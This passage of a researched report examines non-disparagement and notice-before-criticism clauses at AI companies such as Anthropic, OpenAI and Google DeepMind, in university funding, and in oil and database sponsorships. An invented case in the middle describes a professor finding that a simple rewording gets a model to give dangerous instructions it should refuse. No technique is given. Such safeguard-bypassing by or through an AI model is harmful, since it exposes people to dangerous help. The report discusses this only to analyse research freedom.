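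A recognised union could ask Google to remove the clause from everyone's contract, which no individual employee is in a position to demand, but it might not be able to make the company discuss the change. When British law requires an employer to recognise a union, the employer ordinarily has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and anything else depends on agreement. The organisers say their priority is a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, such as work on systems that automate killing.

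### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic's case became public in the summer of 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI had released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had used similar agreements, citing private information whose sources he would not describe. He was confident that the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about it, or anything that might harm its business, and never to reveal the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity.

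Several people from Anthropic replied that they had signed no such agreement. One current employee had reread their contract a few days earlier, and another person, who had left in June 2023, had not been offered one. Other readers quickly noticed that these denials were weak evidence. OpenAI's restrictions were in its exit papers, so its staff would not have found them in their employment contracts either. And anyone who had signed an agreement they could not mention would have had to stay out of the discussion.

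Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then replied for the company and confirmed that it had by default put non-disparagement terms into its severance agreements, and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity. He accepted that using them routinely conflicted with the company's mission, and said it had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. People who had signed were free to disclose that they had, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. He said the company would not enforce the clause against anyone who wanted to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic.

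Habryka had vouched for at least one case, but McCandlish went further and described the terms as a default. Anthropic began removing them about a week after OpenAI backed down, but it told the public only after Habryka had written about them. McCandlish did not say how many people had signed.

McCandlish's promise not to enforce the clause was narrower than the one OpenAI had made in May. It covered only safety concerns, and Anthropic would be the first to judge whether a remark qualified. If a former policy employee said that the company had lobbied to weaken a safety law, that would be a criticism of its politics and arguably also a warning about safety. A cautious person with such an agreement would want a written release before publishing, and McCandlish did not say in his comment that Anthropic would send one to everybody.

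In October 2024 Anthropic made part of this a standing commitment by adding a passage on employment agreements to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. The company promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage staff, former staff or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns about it. Any non-disparagement clause it did offer would leave them free to raise such concerns and to disclose that the clause existed. For future leavers, this ends the secrecy that had made Habryka's claim so hard to check. But a company can rewrite its own policy, so leavers are better protected if the agreement they sign contains the same words.

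### Paying for silence and threatening earned pay

Anthropic's severance terms and OpenAI's exit terms both gave departing staff a financial reason to keep quiet, but only OpenAI's could leave them poorer than before they were asked to sign. If a company offers the engineer with 3,000 vested shares worth $120,000 another $40,000 in severance for signing a non-disparagement clause, the engineer leaves with $160,000 after signing and $120,000 after refusing. Under terms like OpenAI's, the engineer leaves with $120,000 after signing and nothing after refusing.

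The law generally treats the two differently as well. In *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, a lawyer argues that the common law does not usually allow one side to add new terms unless it promises something new in return. Severance that the company did not already owe meets that test, but equity that the employee has already earned does not obviously do so. The lawyer also thought that OpenAI's employment contract had not warned employees of the later terms, because a "general release" does not ordinarily include a lifetime ban on criticism. The lawyer was relying on press reports, not the contracts themselves. Where the law already entitles a dismissed worker to a redundancy payment, that payment fails the test too, so a company that wants silence has to offer money on top.

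The two methods also reach different people. Severance normally goes to people the company has dismissed or made redundant. Someone who resigns in protest usually gets no severance offer and so makes no promise, and at an AI company such a person is especially likely to have a warning to give. OpenAI's terms applied to anyone who left with vested units, for whatever reason.

A non-disparagement clause in a severance agreement can be reasonable. A company that dismissed someone for good reason may expect that person to tell everyone the dismissal was unfair, so it offers money to end the quarrel, and the person can decide whether the right to complain is worth more. But a promise not to discuss the dismissal would be enough for that purpose. It need not be secret or stop the person from criticising the company years later over something in the news. Anthropic's default terms went further than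 that, and its decision to drop them suggests that it did not need them.

Habryka thought paying for silence and threatening a person's savings were similarly bad for public discussion, and he had a point, because the public misses the same warning either way. A large severance offer can also be hard to refuse for somebody with no savings or with a visa that depends on the lost job. Even so, having to pay for every signature limits how widely a company can use such offers, whereas OpenAI could ask everyone to sign without paying extra, as long as people believed the threat.

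Google DeepMind's clause doesn't fit either pattern. The employee got the job in return for signing, and the reports do not link the clause to equity. Google's shares are publicly traded, so a former employee can sell vested shares without waiting for a company-controlled tender offer. A former DeepMind researcher who breaks the clause still risks a lawsuit, but does not start by losing most of their savings. However, people who agree to a clause at hiring are promising silence about things that have not happened yet. Liguori joined in 2023, three years before Google signed its classified Pentagon contract.

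### Meta, Microsoft and policies on raising concerns

Meta has used severance agreements the way Anthropic once did. In 2025 it relied on one from 2017 to stop a former policy executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting a memoir about the company.

In 2022, before the disputes at the AI laboratories, Microsoft announced that its US settlement and separation agreements would no longer contain confidentiality language that stops workers from disclosing conduct they believe to be illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation, sexual assault or a breach of wage law. The pledge would not help a Microsoft engineer who wanted to say that a model had gone on sale before its safety tests were finished, unless the case also involved one of the listed wrongs.

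Companies have also written policies on how staff can raise concerns. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives staff a way to report breaches of it anonymously, and Google refers to its internal channels. These policies are useful to someone who wants a manager or a board to act, but they don't establish whether staff can speak to the public, which is what the DeepMind staff were asking. A policy on internal reporting also does not cancel a promise in a signed contract. Kirsch says he used the formal route to complain about the clause, and left the company with the clause still in force.

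The table sets out the terms for the four companies whose use of a non-disparagement clause has become public.

| Company | When people signed | How long it lasts | What they stood to lose | Carve-outs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On leaving | For life | All vested equity, or access to tender offers | Unknown | Company promised in May 2024 not to enforce it, except where mutual; individually negotiated terms since then unknown |
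| Google DeepMind | With UK employment papers, or in a confidentiality agreement; number of signers unknown | No end date; for new hires, until they leave | Damages or a court order; no reported link to equity | None for protected disclosures, according to Kirsch | Executive's assurance to leavers; no known change to existing contracts |
| Anthropic | In severance agreements and some non-US employment contracts; number of signers unknown | For life in at least one case, according to Habryka | Severance pay; never vested equity, according to the company | Safety concerns, since 2024 | Company began removing it from standard agreements in June 2024; number of formal releases unknown |
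| Meta | On leaving, in Wynn-Williams's case | At least eight years in that case | Damages | Unknown | Meta enforced it in 2025 |

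## How does a duty to give notice before criticism work in a university funding agreement?

Companies that fund university research usually get to read the results before publication, and most universities accept this. A duty to notify the company before criticising it can look like a small addition, since both involve telling the funder and then waiting.

### Ordinary publication review

Carnegie Mellon University publishes the terms it normally offers companies. The company gets 30 days to read a paper before publication and point out any of its own confidential information or any invention it wants to patent. If it wants a patent, the university holds the paper back for up to another 60 days to allow time for filing, so the longest delay is 90 days. The company keeps this right until two years after the agreement ends, but it cannot review or delay student theses.

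The National Academies' model clause sets a 45-day review for both papers and presentations. A patent application can extend the delay by up to 75 days, to 120 in total, but the delay ends as soon as someone files the application. *R2B Contracts* (Anderson, Coblitz and colleagues, 2025), a guide by British and American specialists in research contracts, gives about three months as a typical compromise on patents. It also describes universities agreeing to keep a doctoral thesis in a closed section of the library for one to three years.

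Under the National Academies' clause, the sponsor can have its confidential information deleted and can decide that an invention needs a patent application, but it has no say over the conclusions. Confidential information is only what the sponsor supplied and marked as confidential in writing. If a professor tests a company's AI model and finds that its safeguards fail, that finding is the professor's own result, so the company can't have it deleted. The company would have a stronger argument if the professor had used private access to the model, because the paper might then reveal how the system works.

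UIDP's *Contract Accord 3* (2019) says a sponsor should not be able to block a paper by failing to answer. It notes that some universities never give a company the right to approve publications, and others do so only rarely, such as when national security is at stake.

Universities have legal as well as academic reasons to refuse sponsors a veto over publication. US export controls restrict sharing sensitive technology with foreigners, and universities mostly avoid them through an exemption for research that they intend to publish. Anderson and colleagues explain that the exemption depends on the sponsor having no power to approve publication. A veto could also put a university's tax-exempt status at risk. A company that needs complete secrecy can hire the academic privately as a consultant or use a commercial research firm.

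Written limits do not prevent every misuse of publication delays. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* cites a 1990s survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists, 20% of whom had delayed a publication by more than six months. Of those, 28% (about 6% of everyone surveyed) had done so partly to slow the spread of unwanted results. That 6% includes scientists who held back their own work as well as those whose sponsors made them wait. Most American and Canadian research universities now have written policies that allow only limited delays, usually of less than six months.

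### Notice of an opinion

A duty to give notice before criticism begins when someone wants to criticize the funder, unlike publication review, which begins when researchers have results to publish.

Suppose an AI company pays a computer scientist to study how its model answers medical questions. Publication review covers her paper on that study. A broad notice duty could also cover her newspaper article about the company's data centres, her answer to a student in a public lecture, or her comment to a reporter with a same-day deadline. The usual reasons for review don't apply to the article, because the company has given her no secrets about its data centres and has no patent at stake.

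She may also find it hard to tell what counts as criticism. A paper that ranks the company's model third out of five might count, even if its tone is neutral. If the clause covered more than public statements, it might apply to her referee report on a paper by the company's staff. She could not then give the company notice of a harsh report without breaking the journal's confidentiality rules.

Comments on a company's conduct are usually prompted by the news, and after a 30-day delay few people may still be interested. A funder could fairly point out that universities already accept delays of 90 or 120 days, but those apply only when the sponsor wants a patent, and an academic paper often takes months to get through a journal anyway.

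### Does the university promise, or the professor?

If only "the university" promises to give notice, the natural reading is that the duty covers official statements, such as a press release or a speech by the president, and that a professor writing in her own name does not have to notify the funder. Many academics would still want to know about such a clause, because it may affect what their university will say in their defence.

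A university's promise to a sponsor can indirectly affect its employees. In 1996 the University of Wisconsin–Madison tentatively agreed to a $7.9 million sponsorship deal with the sportswear firm Reebok, which included a clause barring the university from making negative statements about the company. According to Sports Business Daily (1996), the clause also required university officials to respond quickly when employees criticised Reebok. The chancellor said the clause applied only to official statements, and the two sides removed it. Under such wording, a professor could still criticise the sponsor, but the university would have a contractual reason to respond to her.

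A funder that wants notice from individuals can ask them to sign the agreement themselves, or ask the university to promise that its staff will comply. According to the National Academies' guidance, universities already use both methods for confidential information, with some requiring researchers to sign personally and others accepting liability for staff acting within their jobs. A university that accepted liability for notice before criticism would be in breach whenever one of its professors spoke without giving it, so it would have a reason to police them.

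An academic may accept a notice duty for a whole department, including colleagues who did not negotiate it, in order to get one grant. Anderson and colleagues describe, admitting that they overgeneralise, a contracts department that objects to a company's terms while the academic "just wants to the deal to be done". UIDP's accord warns researchers and companies against side agreements about publication, partly because these could make the university lose its export-control exemption.

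### A flaw found a week before a hearing

In an invented case, a professor runs a laboratory on an AI company's grant and has personally agreed to give the company 30 days' notice before criticising it in public. On 1 March she finds that a simple rewording of a request gets the company's newest model to give dangerous instructions it should refuse. A legislative committee has invited her to speak at a hearing on AI safety on 8 March. The company will decide by 30 April whether to renew the grant.

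She sends her notice the same day, so she can speak on 31 March, 23 days after the hearing. To criticise the company at the hearing, she would have had to give notice by 6 February, before she knew there was anything to criticise. Submitting written evidence afterwards may not help, since committees often stop accepting it after a week or two. The dates are invented but plausible. Committees of the US Congress generally have to announce a hearing only a week ahead, so a 30-day notice requirement would rule out most criticism prompted by a hearing. The company could still send its own witness on 8 March, and that witness would know what she had found and could prepare for questions about it.

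The chance to reply is useful to both her and the company. The company might show that she had tested a version it had already withdrawn, which would save her from misleading the committee. Or it might confirm the flaw and start to fix it. But checking a result like hers should take a few days at most. If the company confirms the flaw on 4 March, waiting the remaining 27 days would not make her testimony more accurate.

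The notice clause matters because the company learns of her criticism before anyone else does. Without the clause, the company could still read her testimony in a newspaper and decline to renew her funding. Under terms like Carnegie Mellon's, it could end the agreement at any time on 60 days' notice, paying for work already done and for commitments the university could not cancel. But if it finds out at the hearing, withdrawing the money would punish her after the committee already knew about the flaw. If it finds out on 1 March, a manager can ring her dean on 10 March to talk about next year's budget, while she can still soften or drop what she plans to publish. The manager need not threaten anyone, because the researcher knows how many of her students depend on the grant.

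A funder probably has more influence over a university through future funding than through a lawsuit. *Report Finds Little Recourse for Donors* (Moody, 2026) describes a review of legal cases by the Philanthropy Roundtable, an American donors' group, which found that donors have little leverage when a university rewrites a gift agreement without their consent. A research contract may be easier to enforce than a gift agreement, but a company deciding whether to fund a fourth year would hardly need to go to court.

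The company could also waive the rest of the notice period, for instance by telling her on 5 March that she may testify. She could still criticise the company on 8 March only if it agreed. For anything that cannot wait 30 days, the notice duty therefore works as a prior-approval clause. The company would have something close to a full veto if every change to her text started a new 30 days, or if the period began only when the company acknowledged her message.

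Ordinary publication review might also have delayed her testimony about the flaw. If she found it during the funded project, and her testimony counted as a presentation, which is debatable, the National Academies' 45 days would run until 15 April. But publication review would have left her free to tell the committee that, judging by the company's public record, it tests its models carelessly. Under the notice duty, she would have to withhold that opinion as well until 31 March.

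### Reporters and security researchers also give notice

Some people whose job is to expose problems give notice before they publish. A reporter about to accuse a company normally asks it for comment first, which catches mistakes and lets readers see the company's answer. Researchers who find a security flaw in software commonly tell its maker privately and wait for a fix before publishing the details, a practice known as coordinated disclosure.

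The main difference is who controls the timing. A reporter decides how long the company has to reply, which may be a few hours, and can publish whether or not it does. The company does not normally pay her salary and has no contract to enforce if she publishes without asking for comment.

In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights considered whether the law should turn this custom into a duty. Max Mosley, the former head of motor racing's governing body, had won a privacy case in England against a newspaper that exposed his sex life without warning him. He argued that Britain was obliged to make newspapers notify people before publishing private information about them. The court decided that the right to private life did not require such a duty. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the court saw a risk of a chilling effect, because people with advance warning could seek a court order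 to stop publication. The court was also concerned about political and investigative reporting, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and doubted that the duty would work.

Mosley wanted the state to require notice from every newspaper, whereas a university that signs a notice clause agrees to it in return for money. The ruling does not make such a clause unlawful, but the court's worry about how the subject of a story might use the extra time also applies to a funder. A company with 30 days' warning could go to court and argue that the criticism would reveal its confidential information.

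Coordinated disclosure is the closer comparison for the professor, because she has found a flaw that others could exploit. Software makers sometimes take weeks to repair a flaw, and publishing the details before then would help attackers. But the researcher normally sets the deadline here as well. Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, made a 90-day limit well known, and it has used a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A fixed 30-day duty doesn't get shorter when the danger is more urgent.

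Security researchers also have a narrower reason to wait, which is to avoid spreading instructions for an attack. The professor could respect that reason and still testify on 8 March. She could tell the committee that a simple rewording defeats the model's safeguards, and keep the wording private until the company has repaired the model. Even this might prompt some people to look for the trick, so she would have to weigh that risk against the committee's need to know. A notice duty that covers all criticism would stop her from saying even that much, and it would also apply to criticism of the company's lobbying, which gives attackers nothing to use.

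### The professors' association

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which sets widely used standards for academic freedom in the United States, warned at its founding about the influence of powerful interests. Its 1915 declaration, quoted by Inside Higher Ed, described the "danger of restrictions upon the expression of opinions" that question commercial practices involving large vested interests. The warning fits a notice-before-criticism clause fairly well because it covers opinions as well as research results.

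The AAUP's *1940 Statement of Principles* entitles teachers to full freedom in research and in publishing the results, although it says that paid research should be based on an understanding with the university. It also says that universities should not censor or discipline academics who speak as citizens, but that those academics should be accurate and make clear that they do not speak for the institution. The professor's article about data centres would normally count as speech as a citizen, so a notice duty that covered it would restrict speech that the association thinks a university should leave alone.

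The AAUP's November 2004 *Statement on Corporate Funding* applies the association's principles to industry money. Its examples of sponsors interfering with research include a drug company that tried to stop a journal from publishing an unwelcome study. The statement says contracts should provide for open communication of results, "not subject to the sponsor's permission for publication". Read literally, this rules out prior-approval clauses but allows notice requirements, even when the delay makes a professor miss her chance to testify.

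After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill in 2010, BP offered scientists contracts that could delay publication for up to three years. Nelson, in *From the President*, a column he wrote as head of the association, took the usual limit to be three months and argued that the existing guidelines needed review. The association's longer *Recommended Principles to Guide Academy-Industry Relationships*, published in 2014, allows a delay of at most 30 to 60 days, and only to remove confidential information or seek patents or similar protection. The National Academies' 120 days and the 90 days possible at Carnegie Mellon would both exceed that limit. A 30-day notice duty would be short enough, but it would still not be allowed, because giving a company time to prepare for criticism is not one of the permitted reasons.

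These principles do not bind a university unless it adopts them or writes them into a contract, although universities in England also have legal duties to protect free speech. Staff can try to get similar protection through their union. *Meeting the Moment* (Paris, 2026) describes a contract article on technology that the faculty union at Rutgers University in New Jersey, an AAUP affiliate, proposed in April 2026, after universities had signed multimillion-dollar deals for AI tools. The union wants members to have more say over the technology they use, protection from surveillance, and more openness from the university. Nelson asked in his column whether universities should publish all their corporate contracts online. That would at least let a professor check, before agreeing to testify, whether a university contract promises a company 30 days' notice on her behalf.

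## Which funders have restricted criticism by the institutions they pay?

The known cases of funders restricting criticism by universities come from outside the AI and technology industries, mainly from oil. No public contract appears to require a university to notify an AI or technology company before criticising it, or to promise not to disparage it. But most contracts between AI companies and universities are confidential, and professors usually cannot read their own university's corporate contracts, so the lack of a known example is weak evidence that none exists.

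### What is public about AI companies' deals

Horst Eidenmueller, a professor of commercial law at Oxford, writes in *Wrong Way Round* (Oxford Law Blogs) that to his knowledge no university has published its licence agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft or Google. Oxford gives all staff and students ChatGPT Edu, the version OpenAI sells to universities, but has not disclosed the fee. Eidenmueller had to infer from indirect evidence that Oxford pays OpenAI rather than the reverse. With so little disclosed, outsiders are unlikely to learn whether the contract restricts criticism.

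Outsiders have mostly obtained contracts between funders and universities through freedom-of-information laws, which cover state universities in the United States and most universities in Britain, but generally not private American ones such as Harvard. A company's announcement is a poor substitute for the contract. In 2019 Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years for an institute on the ethics of AI. Facebook described the institute as independent, but that does not show whether the university accepted any limit on what its staff may say about Facebook.

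In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million in grants for research on AI safety and well-being. Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, objected that grants of $5,000 to $100,000 were too small for good research on mental health, and that OpenAI was withholding its records of how people use its products. They did not allege that grantees had to keep quiet about the company. This is some evidence that the grants had no such condition, since they would have had good reason to mention it. But they were writing in the month of the announcement, probably before anyone had signed a grant agreement.

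### OpenAI's contract with California State University

One contract with an AI company is public. OpenAI signed it with California State University (CSU) on 17 January 2025, and the news organisation CalMatters has published a copy. It is a purchase, not a grant. CSU agreed to pay $1.92 million for 40,000 users in the first half of 2025 and $15 million, or $2.50 per person per month, for 500,000 users in the following year.

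The prior-approval clause in OpenAI's contract with CSU binds the company, which needs the university's written consent each time it wants to use CSU's name or logo in its marketing or publish a case study about CSU.

The confidentiality clause requires each side to protect business, technical or financial information it receives from the other, if the other side has marked it confidential or it obviously ought to be. The clause does not cover information that is already public or that the recipient worked out independently. A professor who finds that ChatGPT gives her students bad medical advice can therefore publish the finding without breaching the clause. But an administrator who read one of OpenAI's security audits and thought the company's security was poor could not publicly explain why, because the contract classes those audits as confidential.

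CSU's contract with OpenAI has no term of its own about criticising the company. But it incorporates three sets of OpenAI policies, including a Sharing and Publication Policy, so CSU has accepted those terms too.

Safety researchers might have more trouble with the rule that CSU must not let its users "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which has no exemption for research. The professor in the invented case, who got past a model's safeguards by rewording a request, might have broken this rule if she was using her university account. OpenAI could then ask CSU to suspend the account, and could suspend it itself if CSU was slow. The company has a good reason for the rule, since people also bypass safeguards to do harm. The rule does not prohibit publishing a flaw, but it might deter cautious researchers from looking for one.

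People at CSU have openly criticised its contract with OpenAI. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI*, reports that by March 2026 more than 1,600 faculty, students and alumni had signed a petition against renewing it. CSU renewed it anyway, for $39 million over three years, according to Feedbagel's *CSU system renews OpenAI contract for $39 million over three years*. Mills Rodrigo adds that CSU's AI programme also involves Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Meta, but that the OpenAI contract is the only major financial arrangement CSU has disclosed.

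Eidenmueller argues that AI companies should pay universities like Oxford for the publicity when they adopt products such as ChatGPT, because other universities follow their lead. Companies already pay to put their names on business schools and stadiums. Universities might well get more money from sponsorship, but it could also make it harder for them to criticize the companies. Nobody finds it strange when a customer complains about a supplier, whereas a sponsor is paying for goodwill, and several of the known non-disparagement clauses come from sponsorship deals.

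### Database companies and the DeWitt clause

Technology companies have long used software licences to restrict what researchers publish about their products. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, then an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, wrote a set of standard speed tests for database software with his colleagues Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill. They tested several commercial products, found that Oracle's database was very slow, and published the results. In an interview, *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002), DeWitt recalled that Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, rang DeWitt's department chair and said, "You have to fire this guy," but the university kept him.

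Oracle then added a licence term that forbade users to publish test results. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) attributes the term to Ellison personally, citing Wikipedia. Other vendors copied it, and it became known as the DeWitt clause. According to DeWitt and Levine, in *Not just correct, but correct and fast*, IBM was the only database vendor that did not add one. Microsoft's SQL Server licence, as quoted in Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause*, requires users to get "Microsoft's prior written approval" before disclosing the results of any benchmark test to a third party. DeWitt and Levine both worked for Microsoft by 2008, when they published their history.

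This prior-approval clause applies to all results, but in practice it mainly stops embarrassing ones, because a vendor has no reason to refuse permission for flattering ones.

Vendors could defend the clause by arguing that speed tests are easy to get wrong. DeWitt and Levine observe that customers essentially never match the speeds vendors report, possibly because customers can't tune the software as well. A badly configured test would mislead buyers and hurt the company unfairly. However, DeWitt and Levine also mention rumours that vendors built special versions of their products just to do well on the tests. Outside researchers would be most likely to expose that, and the clause prevented them from publishing.

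Because outsiders could not publish test results, the vendors had to publish their own. In 1988 two industry figures started the Transaction Processing Performance Council, a group of hardware and software companies that agreed on rules for testing. The council made independent audits compulsory in 1993. Buyers got figures they could compare, and databases became much faster. But the figures covered only the agreed tests. For about ten years, DeWitt and Levine write, the main vendors competed on simple banking transactions and mostly neglected how their products handled complicated queries. Academics would have needed the vendors' permission to publish test results that showed this neglect.

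Databricks, which also sells database software, dropped its own DeWitt clause in 2021. Dicken writes in *Transparency in benchmarking* that PlanetScale, a smaller company, used to have one too, and that many cloud vendors still restrict comparative tests. A similar clause in an AI company's terms would let the company decide which safety tests of its models could be published. CSU's contract has no such ban in its own text.

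### The Science Museum, Shell and Equinor

The Science Museum agreed to restrict what it said about Shell for the term of an exhibition about capturing carbon dioxide, which opened in May 2021. The clause, published by Channel 4 News, required the museum and its trustees to take reasonable care not to "make any statement or issue any publicity" that they could foresee would discredit Shell or damage its goodwill or reputation. It also covered "any conduct or matter" with that effect, so it might have applied to hosting a talk by one of Shell's critics.

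Culture Unstained, a group that campaigns against oil sponsorship, had obtained the contract under the Freedom of Information Act. The Museums Association reported that a museum spokesman called the wording part of a "standard, reciprocal commercial clause" that appears in most of the sponsorship agreements the museum drafts. He added that the museum had signed the contract after the exhibition's content was complete, so it could not have influenced the curators. Shell said that it fully respected the museum's independence and that debate was essential.

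The point about timing is a good answer to the charge that Shell shaped the exhibition, but the clause mattered more for what the museum's leaders could say about Shell while the exhibition was running. Culture Unstained argued that it discouraged staff from talking about Shell's business at a museum explaining climate change to the public. Chris Garrard, the group's co-director, later said that such clauses seemed to lead senior managers to defend their sponsors in the media. Managers at the museum did defend working with energy companies, but they had chosen to take the money and may simply have believed what they said.

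The clause did not bind people outside the museum. Emma Sayer, an ecologist who had contributed to the exhibition, told Channel 4 News that she was embarrassed by Shell's involvement and had asked the museum to remove her name.

In February 2023 the Guardian reported a clause with nearly the same wording in the Science Museum's contract with Equinor, the Norwegian oil company that sponsored its interactive gallery, Wonderlab. The museum told Civil Society that it would leave such clauses out of new agreements (*Science Museum ends sponsorship clauses after ‘gagging’ allegations*, 2023). It did not concede that the clauses had done any harm. It blamed "misreporting", and said that it wanted to avoid further misinterpretation and that all its contracts guaranteed its editorial control. Civil Society did not report any change to existing agreements.

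Equinor said that it had never asked for the clause and that the museum had written the contract. This fits what the museum's spokesman said in 2021 about the agreements the museum drafts. If Equinor is right, the museum presumably included the clause because it was in its template. A university with a similar template could delete the clause without having to persuade anyone.

### Oil companies' research contracts

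A sponsor can also shape what researchers say by choosing which research to fund. *Big Oil Goes to College* (Washburn 2010), a report for the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, examined ten contracts under which energy companies paid American universities for research, mostly on biofuels and other alternative energy. The report gives the ten-year total as both $833 million and $883 million. BP accounted for $500 million, through an institute at the University of California, Berkeley, and two partner institutions. Washburn obtained most of the contracts through state public-records requests.

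All ten contracts preserved the university's right to publish, but several allowed long delays, including one of up to seven months and another of up to a year. The National Academies' model clause allows at most 120 days. Washburn was more worried about who chose the research. Academics lacked a majority on the partnership's governing body in nine of the ten contracts, and companies fully controlled it in four. Under eight of the contracts, the sponsors alone decided which faculty proposals to fund. None required independent experts to review the proposals.

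Washburn's main findings include no ban on criticising a sponsor. A company that decides which studies to fund has less need for such a ban because it can reject studies that seem likely to embarrass it. Professors at these universities could still criticise the company in a newspaper, but they were less likely to get funding to collect evidence for their criticism.

Doug Hooker, who directed renewable energy at a field office of the US Department of Energy, defended these partnerships. He told Washburn that private money stretched the public budget, improved the success rate and made companies more committed to the technology. Companies usually put up between 20 and 50 per cent of a project's cost, and it is not unreasonable for them to want a say in choosing the project. Washburn warns that some of her legal reviewers' ratings were subjective and that, as far as she knew, no court had tested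 the contracts. She had identified more than 55 large agreements of this kind, so the ten reviewed may not be typical.

Louisiana State University (LSU) put similar influence up for sale. Shell gave the university $25 million in 2022 for an energy institute, and LSU's fundraising foundation then offered other oil and chemical companies a list of options. Sneath (2024) reports in *Top Louisiana University Lets Oil Firms Influence Research* that a company could pay $5 million to weigh in on faculty research activities. For $100,000, it could take part in a single study, with "robust" powers of review and access to all the resulting intellectual property. These terms did not mention criticism either, and the institution had drafted them, as at the Science Museum.

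### BP's scientists after the Gulf spill

BP's contracts after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico restricted scientists much more directly, at a time when officials needed their data to plan the recovery. BP was hiring experts to work on its behalf in the official assessment of the spill's ecological damage. Grist's *BP launches effort to control scientific research of oil disaster* (2010) names Louisiana State, Mississippi State and Texas A&M as universities whose scientists had signed contracts. Inside Higher Ed reported that more than one scientist told the local newspaper, the Press-Register, that the rate suggested in one contract offer was $250 an hour.

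A BP contract obtained by the BBC barred scientists from publishing the research they did for the company. It also barred them from discussing their data for at least three years, or until the government gave final approval to BP's restoration plan for the whole Gulf, according to AFP's *BP accused of trying to silence science on spill* (2010). Bresnahan (2010), in *BP accused of 'buying academic silence'*, adds that the scientists had to take instructions from BP's lawyers. An opinion article in Inside Higher Ed warned that this could bring their findings under lawyer-client privilege, which keeps a client's dealings with its lawyers out of court. It also noted that scientists under contract could testify for BP but not against it.

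The restrictions in BP's contracts with scientists were confidentiality clauses. Scientists who signed could still criticize BP, but they could not support the criticism with measurements they had made for the company.

BP told the BBC that it "does not place restrictions on academics speaking about scientific data". Joel Waltzer, an environmental lawyer in New Orleans, read the contract and said that the statement did not match its terms. BP was facing lawsuits, and it could have made the better argument that both sides in such cases routinely hire experts who work in confidence. Few people would have objected if it had hired two or three, but it said it had hired more than a dozen with knowledge of the Gulf, and it approached at least one whole university department. Each specialist who signed left fewer to advise the government or the people whose livelihoods the spill had destroyed.

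Bob Shipp, head of marine sciences at the University of South Alabama, told BP's lawyers that his staff would need total control of their data and the freedom to share it with other scientists and submit it to peer review. "They left and we never heard back from them," he said.

On 29 July 2010 the chairmen of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and its energy subcommittee wrote to BP America's president. They asked for every contract BP had signed since the Deepwater Horizon explosion with scientists and academics about the effects of the spill or the restoration of the Gulf. They wrote that "the disaster in the Gulf of Mexico is not a private matter" and that shielding findings behind legal privilege could seriously impede the recovery. Their letter relied on press reports. According to an opinion article in Inside Higher Ed, many academics were declining BP's offers or withdrawing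 from contracts they had signed.

### When universities refuse

Shipp lost the work when he kept his department's independence, but in spring 2026 the University of California (UC) refused Google's terms and still got a chance at the money. Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, had invited proposals for two programmes, one on AI for government and one on AI for science. Applicants had to accept its terms to apply, and Google had indicated that the terms were not negotiable.

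On 2 April Warner (2026), who directs sponsored projects at UC Irvine, told colleagues that no UC campus could apply to either programme. He cited the terms on indemnification (a promise to cover the other side's losses and legal costs), warranties and giving up legal rights, "among others". UC was working with other American universities to explain the problem to Google. After Google revised the terms, Irvine could apply to the science programme, whose deadline had moved from 17 April to 1 May. Warner did not say whether UC could still apply to the government programme, which had been due to close on 3 April.

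None of the terms Warner named concerned criticism, but the episode shows that Google will change a "nonnegotiable" term when enough universities refuse it together. Google would probably give up a notice-before-criticism clause more easily than protection from lawsuits, which can be expensive. It is less certain that universities would fight as hard over such a clause. UC objected to legal risk, which a university's lawyers look for in every contract, and a notice duty would burden the university itself very little.

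Universities that refuse a funder's terms don't always get them changed. Harvard University's *Updates Regarding Problematic Terms and Conditions* (2024) describes a similar dispute with the Bezos Earth Fund, an environmental charity founded by Jeff Bezos. Harvard and many of its peers objected to the fund's terms on liability, intellectual property and the use of their names. The fund had not agreed to any changes by September 2024, so they decided not to apply. Harvard also objected that the fund could change the terms of a grant on its own. A funder with that power could start requiring advance notice of criticism after the university had already hired people with the money.

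Harvard and UC can afford to turn down a grant, but a smaller college may not be able to. Even so, a university may need less bargaining power to remove a non-disparagement clause than these disputes suggest. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked Reebok to drop the clause from their tentative five-year sponsorship deal, the company agreed and the two sides went on with the deal, Sports Business Daily reported. By then the clause had become a public controversy, and defending it would have harmed Reebok more than a professor's criticism of its shoes. A university that asked before the contract became public might have had to argue harder.

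## When does United States law void these clauses?

Reebok gave up its clause under public pressure. Someone who has already signed, without press attention, needs a legal reason why the company can't enforce the promise. The United States has no general law against non-disparagement clauses, and courts normally hold adults to what they sign. The exceptions come from contract doctrine and various statutes. Most of these statutes protect certain people talking about certain subjects, often only to certain listeners.

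The First Amendment restricts only public bodies, such as cities and state universities, so it is little help against a private company. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a non-disparagement clause in Baltimore's settlement with Ashley Overbey, who had accused the city's police of abuse. The city had withheld half of her $63,000 because she answered hostile online comments about her case. The court held that the public's interest in hearing such complaints outweighed the city's interest in silence. A professor could make the same argument if a state university tried to enforce a promise not to criticise a funder, but would have more difficulty if the funder enforced the promise itself.

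### Can a company pay for silence with equity already earned?

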